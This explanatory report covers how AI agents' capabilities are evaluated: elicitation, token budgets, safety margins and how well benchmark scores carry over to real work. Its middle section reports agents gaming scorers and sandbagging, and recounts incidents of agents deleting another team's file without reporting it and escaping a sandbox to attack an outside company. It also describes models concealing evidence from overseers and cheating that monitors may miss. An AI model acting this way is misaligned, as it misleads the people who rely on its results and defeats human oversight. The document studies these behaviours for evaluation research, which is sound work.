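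Even a careful review can inflate the score, because evaluators look for faults mainly in failed runs. METR found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max didn't have. Excluding those tasks raised the model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this check "highly biased" because nobody had looked for broken tasks in successful runs. Excluding the same tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about the same proportion, 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

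METR described the whole procedure as reasoned guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the types of failure behave as it expected.

### What training and scaffolds add

In a separate experiment, METR (2024) measured how much elicitation had improved GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, the model succeeded on 5% of them in a simple scaffold. OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. That gain was comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

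METR then tried to improve the agent itself. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and it trained a copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

An evaluator who tests a raw model could therefore miss most of what it can do. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. The figures are rough, though. METR spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, so 5% may be unfairly low. The team could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and someone with the weights might have got well beyond 38%.

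A bad scaffold can easily make a model look weaker than it is. In earlier tests, two open-source scaffolds that were popular at the time, AutoGPT and a version of LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. Commercial scaffolds are much better now, and many people expect them to beat METR's plain ones. METR (2026) tested this by comparing time horizons across many resamples of its tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, about what we would expect if the two were equally good. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

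This may be because companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed its four-step plan, found that the solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

Teams of agents haven't brought a clear advantage in these tests either. Claude Code can start extra agents to search code or plan. Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, uses an advisor, several agents that propose actions and several more that rate them. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in a simple loop, but Opus 4.5 did worse. These are small teams working on a single task, so the results are weak evidence about what hundreds of agents could do by dividing up a large project.

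### How large a budget is enough?

Under METR's 2024 protocol, the computing budget for a task should be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it. At an assumed $100 an hour, an eight-hour task would get at least $1,600.

Evaluators have since found that they can buy many tokens for much less. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents far larger token budgets than usual on hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At $100 an hour, $60 would satisfy METR's rule only for tasks that take a person up to 18 minutes. This shortfall matters if agents would do better with a larger budget.

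Raising the token limit from 10 million to 50 million let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's hacking tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling.

The effect on time horizons is larger still. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading 80% time horizon on these tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens. Newer models also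 make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the growth trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger limit.

AISI had kept the 2.5-million limit in its regular measurements because, without it, the best models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. A tight limit is a fair way to compare models, but a low score under one doesn't show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

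METR has seen much less benefit from larger token budgets on its own software tasks. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. When it raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the preliminary time-horizon estimate barely changed. This may be because METR's suite then had few very long tasks, which need the most tokens.

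How hard evaluators must push a model also depends on the subject being tested. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much more inference compute than usual on five public tests.

| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
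| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Both tests started with large budgets, so these small gains don't show that tokens are unimportant for software. HealthBench is a clearer example of extra tokens hardly helping, since its budget rose more than six-hundredfold. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit.

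A sensible evaluator would keep raising the budget until the score levels off. If it never does, the whole curve of scores against spending is more informative than any single score. METR (2026) describes summarising such a curve by the highest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money.

Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the token budget is too small for most runs to finish, falls as a larger budget lets more of them succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for someone who wants many successes, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once might rationally spend far more.

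### Ten attempts instead of one

An agent that has a 20% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If each attempt costs $10 and failures do no harm, a success costs only $50 on average. But this calculation requires the attempts to be independent, and someone or something has to recognise the success.

Suppose the 20% is an average over many tasks. If the agent always solves one task in five and never solves the others, ten attempts at each task still give a 20% success rate. If it has a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, ten attempts give just under 50%. In METR's data, attempts at the same task usually have the same result, so the 89% calculated from a 20% chance on every task will often be far too high.

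If an agent writes ten different proofs, each with a 20% chance of being correct, and picks one at random because it can't tell which are correct, its chance of being right is still 20%. An agent trying to break into a computer system benefits more from repeated attempts, because it can usually tell when one has worked. In a 2024 study cited in METR's review, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as the number of attempts rose over four orders of magnitude. When answers couldn't be checked automatically, the usual methods of choosing among them stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

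McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps to tell models whether their answers are right, by letting them submit many answers in one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised the success rate by 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Even the 9-point gain is inflated, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most of the tests.

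In one experiment, replacing one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. It added only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. The newest models generally gained least from splitting the budget, and some did worse on FrontierMath. Evaluators should therefore try both approaches, since the better choice depends on the task and the model.

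### A margin for later improvements

A model can become more capable after its evaluation. The developer may train it further, users may find better prompts and tools, and someone who steals it may fine-tune it for crime. These are *post-training enhancements*. METR's protocol accounts for them by adjusting the measured score upwards before comparing it with a danger threshold.

Evaluators can estimate this safety margin by measuring how much past enhancements raised scores, as METR's GPT-4 experiment did. Based on its results, an evaluator might add around 8 percentage points for modest work on the scaffold of a well-trained model, and far more for a raw model. But the tasks in that experiment weren't particularly dangerous. Developers may have done less to improve their models at dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for easy gains.

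*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* expresses the gains from these enhancements as multiples of training compute. If a new tool makes a model perform as well as one trained with five times the compute, the gain is five. This gain can be compared directly with the extra compute a developer plans to use for a larger model, although a tool with a gain of five on one kind of task may give no gain on another.

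Evaluators can also extrapolate from the trend. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI's models could do over the following six months. It resampled its data repeatedly, each time drawing a plausible current horizon and growth rate for OpenAI's models. It also moved the starting date back, in case OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before release. In 97.5% of the projections, the horizon in April 2026 was below 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought most reasonable variations of this analysis would stay under 20 hours, still short of what it considered dangerous.

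This margin covers both improvements to the existing model and successor models, assuming no major breakthrough. It looks less generous in hindsight, because by February 2026 METR's corrected central estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, close to the projection's worst case. The projection wasn't wrong, since it concerned a different company's models and METR had changed its suite in the meantime.

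Falling prices make the margin harder to set. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the same money would buy a little over three doublings of the token budget. At the rate in AISI's example, that would add about 18 percentage points to the success rate without any change to the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, notes that enhancements scale much further with reasoning models for this reason. The review scored one policy at 25% for its account of post-training enhancements and called for details of the enhancements and forecasts behind the policy's safety buffer.

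### The product or the strongest version?

Safety evaluations usually need to measure the strongest version of an agent that an adversary could build, while a company deciding whether to buy the agent needs to know how well it works as sold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends elicitation comparable to what a motivated bad actor would do, on models whose safeguards don't suppress their abilities. OpenAI followed this practice in September 2026, when it tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills without production safeguards. On one test, the model turned known flaws into working attacks 42.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

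An adversary's access determines how strong a version of the model they could build. Anyone can retrain a model with public weights, so its evaluation has to include fine-tuning. Customers of an online service can usually change only the prompts and tools, but with so many customers, some will try things the evaluators didn't. If theft of the weights is a serious possibility, evaluators have to assume the thief can retrain the model too.

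The DeepMind document says that a model can always be improved further, so evaluators have no natural place to stop. They could put in more effort than any attacker would, but the document says this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It seems reasonable to go beyond the likely attacker on easy improvements, such as removing refusals or raising the token budget, and to let the safety margin cover harder ones.

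If the strongest version is dangerous, evaluators also need to test whether the product's safeguards work. But the product's score is a poor measure of the model's ability. In METR's preliminary tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, OpenAI's own product. In METR's scaffold, on a slightly different set of tasks, its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes.

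## What happens when the model cheats or knows it is being tested?

An agent's own behaviour can make a result misleading, no matter how carefully evaluators set the agent up. In *reward hacking*, an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task as intended, so the score overstates its ability. In *sandbagging*, it deliberately does badly, so the score understates its ability. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may leave the score unchanged but makes behaviour in the test a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

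### Reward hacking in 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model cheated on METR's tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code worked out the correct answer, then timed o3's program and checked its output against that answer. o3's program searched the running scoring code for the answer and returned it instead of calculating it. It also switched off a step that the scoring code needed for accurate timing, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

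METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, but in at least 30% of its runs on RE-Bench's machine-learning problems. On one of those problems, METR eventually found cheating in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because agents could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given them the idea. RE-Bench is also harder and used a different scaffold. A model's cheating rate can therefore change a lot from one test to another.

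In many cases o3 seemed to know that it was cheating. After it produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knew of only one similar case among the people it paid to do its tasks, even though they earned more for better scores. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

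A model gets no reward for its score in METR's tests. METR thinks models learn to cheat during training, where exploiting a flawed scoring method does earn a reward, and then do the same in tests that look similar.

### Rates in late 2026

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios, for 9 of the 20 models.

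| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario can determine the order of the best models. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be due to chance.

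Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than gaming a score. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

Results can differ considerably between sets of scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's test, but on an unfinished benchmark that peralice helps to run, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Buyers and regulators should be wary of treating any one of these figures as a fixed property of a model.

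Every model tried to cheat at least sometimes on the hacking tests in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking computers that weren't the target. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

Some of these attempts could have done damage outside the test. AISI once made a task impossible by mistake, and the agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic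 scorer.

Cheating rates measured on single agents may underestimate cheating in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing that a teammate had, and 94% did if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Evaluators therefore have to test agents in teams if they want to know how teams will behave.

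### Scoring a run with cheating in it

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same simple scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.

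METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | — |

Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, honestly passes three, honestly fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them and 70% if they count as successes. Its honest ability could be anywhere in this range, since an agent may cheat because it can't do a task or because cheating is quicker. Discarding the cheats assumes that the agent would have done as well on those four tasks as on the other six. If agents cheat mostly on hard tasks, this approach overstates their ability. In METR's case, it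 also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

Counting cheating runs as failures seems the best default, since they contain no evidence that the agent can do the task. But the resulting score may be too low, which is more dangerous in a safety test than a score that is too high. A cheating run may also show a different ability. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. An evaluator worried about hacking or sabotage should record that skill, even while failing the run.

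METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on the developer's own results. Closing each loophole and rerunning the affected tasks would provide better evidence, but this takes time, and the agent may find another loophole.

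Evaluators also have to decide what counts as cheating. In many runs of one task, o3 wrote code to read answers that it wrongly believed were available. METR counted this as reward hacking, but admitted that it's unclear whether looking for nonexistent answers is cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra plays chess in a test of "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be luck. At least some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions, but they can't explain o3's cheating, which continued after METR had told it not to cheat.

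### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators mostly catch cheating by reading transcripts. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores.

An early comparison gives some idea of how many cheats these checks miss. METR searched a set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's RE-Bench runs by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. The first method found three cheats and the second found four, with two found by both, for a total of five. If the two methods miss cheats independently, a standard estimate of the true number is 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6, which suggests that one cheat escaped both. The true number could easily be higher, because a subtle cheat may both go unnoticed by the model reading the transcript and produce an unremarkable score.

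AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes and, as far as it knows, has missed no successful cheats. It describes the rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds. NIST, the US government's standards agency, also had people confirm every successful cheat it reported, and warned that its search could have missed others. Reviewing flagged runs by hand can remove false alarms but can't find cheats in runs that weren't flagged.

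Two other sources of evidence are the model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes while it works) and its answers to direct questions. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR built a classifier to search the reasoning in 2,752 of its past queries to o3. METR read the 15 that the classifier rated most suspicious and confirmed that they contained reasoning about reward hacking. It read only ten of the others, too few to show how many cases the classifier had missed.

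AISI's later results are less encouraging. Models often wrote nothing about a cheat in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. A confession is useful evidence of cheating, but a denial or a chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating is very weak evidence that the model didn't cheat.

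Designers can also build tasks that allow cheating to be detected automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts Terminal-Bench by planting shortcuts whose use a program can reliably detect. This avoids relying on a reader's judgment, but it measures only the use of planted shortcuts and may underestimate cheating by a model that recognises them as traps. peralice found that Fable 5.2 had a cheating rate near zero in most such environments, but that it exploited weaknesses in a normal public task and seemed to exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

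Falling cheating rates are hard to interpret. METR warned in 2025 that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. METR preferred that developers use the monitor to find loopholes in training tasks and then close them. A rate of 0.8% could mean that a model has become more honest, that its cheating has become harder to detect, or both.

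### Recognising a test

Models have been fairly good at telling tests from real use since at least 2025. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as tests or real use. Given one random example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both people and models found agents' transcripts easier to classify than ordinary chats, which is a problem for autonomy evaluations because they test models as agents.

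A model that can recognise a test may still behave the same way in one. In November 2026 peralice took a task with a planted shortcut and added one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one obviously artificial task. The line may also have served as a reminder to behave well, whether or not the model had already guessed that it was being tested.

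If the difference is real, it matters most for tests of propensity, which are meant to predict what the model will do when nobody is testing it. In a capability test, a successful hack shows that the agent can hack, whether or not it knew about the test. Awareness distorts a capability score only if it changes how hard or how sensibly the agent works, as it may have done when Fable 5.2 treated customers' complaints in a vending simulation as exam questions.

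Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time otherwise, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Its measured cheating rate will be 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%, or about 10%, which is less than a third of its rate in real use. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic and search transcripts for remarks about being tested. METR saw substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol's transcripts. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks doesn't prove it was unaware. Comparing behaviour with and without an explicit statement that this is a test, as peralice did, can reveal some effects of awareness, but not if the model recognises the test without being told.

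Monitoring real use avoids much of this problem. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company caught misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. The argument has some force, but catching overt misbehaviour is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch misbehaviour a model conceals well. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade the monitors.

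METR thinks the usual tests before release cannot settle this, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Outside evaluators often lack that access. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is harder to find than cheating because it leaves no suspicious success to inspect. It is also harder to recognise than an open refusal or a failure caused by a broken tool, which evaluators can usually identify and fix. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, set up tests in which a model learned that its developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored highly. Some models then gave wrong answers on purpose. Researchers have also practised finding hidden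 abilities by training models to hide them. This work shows that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so in ordinary evaluations.

Reading the model's transcripts and reasoning is the simplest check for sandbagging. A model may write that it intends to fail, or it may find the right solution and then submit something worse. Reviewers who find neither still can't rule out sandbagging, for the same reason that they can't rule out cheating when the chain of thought shows no sign of it.

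Evaluators can also look for odd patterns in scores. It is worth investigating an agent that fails one-hour tasks but passes four-hour tasks in the same subject, or one that suddenly scores far below its predecessor. Multiple-choice tests allow a stricter check. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and fewer than 13 would be very unlikely. A model that scored 10 would probably have known many of the answers it avoided. Long agent tasks have no such guessing rate, and agents' abilities are uneven enough that odd patterns can appear even when an agent isn't holding back. A model that holds back by a similar amount on every task could also produce a smooth pattern, which this check would miss.

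The most forceful check for sandbagging is to train the model further on correct solutions and test it again. If it could already do the tasks, a little training may be enough to bring out the ability. AISI tried this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but training sometimes improved the honest models too.

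A jump in the score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Evaluators who only want to know how dangerous the model could become can use the higher score whatever caused the jump. If the score doesn't rise, the model may still have a hidden ability that this training failed to bring out. The training also requires correct solutions, which are scarcest for the longest and hardest tasks.

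## Do test scores predict how well an AI works alone on real jobs?

Even when an agent tries its best on a test, its score may be a poor guide to how well it would do similar work in an office. METR began its 2025 time-horizon paper by acknowledging that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". Yet according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

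In a test of removing duplicate records, the author planted the duplicates, so a script can check the agent's work in seconds. In a real bank, two records with the same name and address might belong to a father and son. A clerk who has worked there for years may know that one branch used to type surnames first, although nobody wrote this down. If the agent merges the wrong records, a customer may lose access to their money before anyone notices. The bank may not know exactly what it wants until it has seen a first attempt.

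Test authors leave these complications out to keep tasks fair to newcomers and easy to score. Developers also train models on problems that a program can check, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America names coding and maths as the fields where this training has driven progress. Agents therefore get the most practice at the kind of work that tests measure best. Real jobs are easier in one respect, since a worker who is unsure can ask a colleague and try again if the first attempt fails.

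### Code that passes the tests

In software, automatic tests and people can judge the same piece of work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. For each problem, an agent writes a change to the project's code, and the benchmark runs automatic tests on it. In a real project, the change would go to a *maintainer*, who decides whether to merge it (accept it into the official code).

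In 2025 METR's staff reviewed the work of an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 demanding tasks. The human solutions to these tasks changed more than 500 lines of code on average. The agent passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged none of its solutions ready to merge.

METR published a larger study in March 2026. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for 95 of the problems. The agents used five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a change came from a person or an AI, and METR asked them to review it almost exactly as they would in real life.

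Maintainers are not consistent judges, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the agents' merge rates by 68% to allow for this, so a merge rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that had passed the automatic tests. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score.

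The maintainers rejected some of the code only because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other code failed to fix the reported problem or broke something else, so the tests missed real faults as well as poor style. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but mostly with code that the maintainers then rejected for its quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

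This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of better work, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the flaws. Automatic tests can also reject solutions that work because, as OpenAI points out, people write them to validate one particular change. To check for this, METR had maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, and found a valid change for only 1 of 27 problems.

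It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Adjusted merge rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR looked only at models that led the field on release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. All the models in the study are now more than a year old, so the one-half figure may not apply to late-2026 agents.

How much the gap matters for safety depends on the threat model. A criminal who asks an agent for a worm needs code that works and doesn't care about its style, so for that threat evaluators should count only rejections for code that didn't work. An AI company that wants agents to take over its research has to maintain the code they write, so the maintainers' standard is closer to the right one.

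### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI can study real delegated work on a large scale because its researchers use coding agents throughout the day. It published early results in September 2026 in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* and newer ones that November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the previous six months, however, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

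EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the November comparison used an updated method. The first two rows of the table give the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The other two rows give rough time horizons, estimated by fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates at the geometric midpoints of the task-length ranges (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

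| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

A curve fitted to only two points is unreliable, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. Still, the table suggests that agents became much more likely to complete a long task alone without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

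Success also varied widely with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without intervention 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reports the second figure on the news site TechRadar as a 75% failure rate. That overstates the problem, because the 75% includes tasks that agents finished with as little as one hint from a researcher.

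Interventions are ambiguous. A researcher may step in because the agent is stuck or because the researcher now wants something different.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did in September, probably removes many of the tasks that need judgment, since the uncertain ones are likely to be those where even a researcher would struggle to tell good work from bad. Real workplace data can therefore lean towards checkable work too, though less than a benchmark does. Leaving them out also makes the success rate less certain. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 40, and have uncertain outcomes on 20. The reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

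### Where the work needs judgment

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It graded the output against a list of qualities it expects from an employee, with 100% meaning it would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

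Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it. The 65% figure also doesn't mean that the agents are two-thirds of the way to automating the job, since they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A program could confirm that the experiment ran and produced a table of results, but a grader needs some understanding of the subject to see that the table is meaningless.

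In November, Hong tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore differ a good deal at real work. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious weakness in an agent working alone, because it has no reason to redo poor work that it can't recognise as poor.

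None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always make the models look inadequate. One research group's standard is also an unusual measure, and two of the Claude models did match a contractor's work at analysing a data centre.

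METR has found a similar divide in its own tests. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. For the same reason, METR qualified its verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, calling it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR based that verdict largely on the model's result in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which is scored by the time taken to reach a fixed target.

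For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR added tasks that no script could score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. A good design requires judging what is worth measuring and how the measurement might go wrong. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although Newsroom America reports that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a grade of "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The bar is presumably somewhat lower than what METR would need to use a design.

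In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's September evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) had already included a collection of rated conceptual arguments. Such ratings allow an automatic comparison even though no score is provably correct, but the result then depends on the raters' judgment. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

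### An agent in charge of a shop

The tests so far cover single tasks. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested an AI on a whole job in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers and suppliers by message, while people did the physical work.

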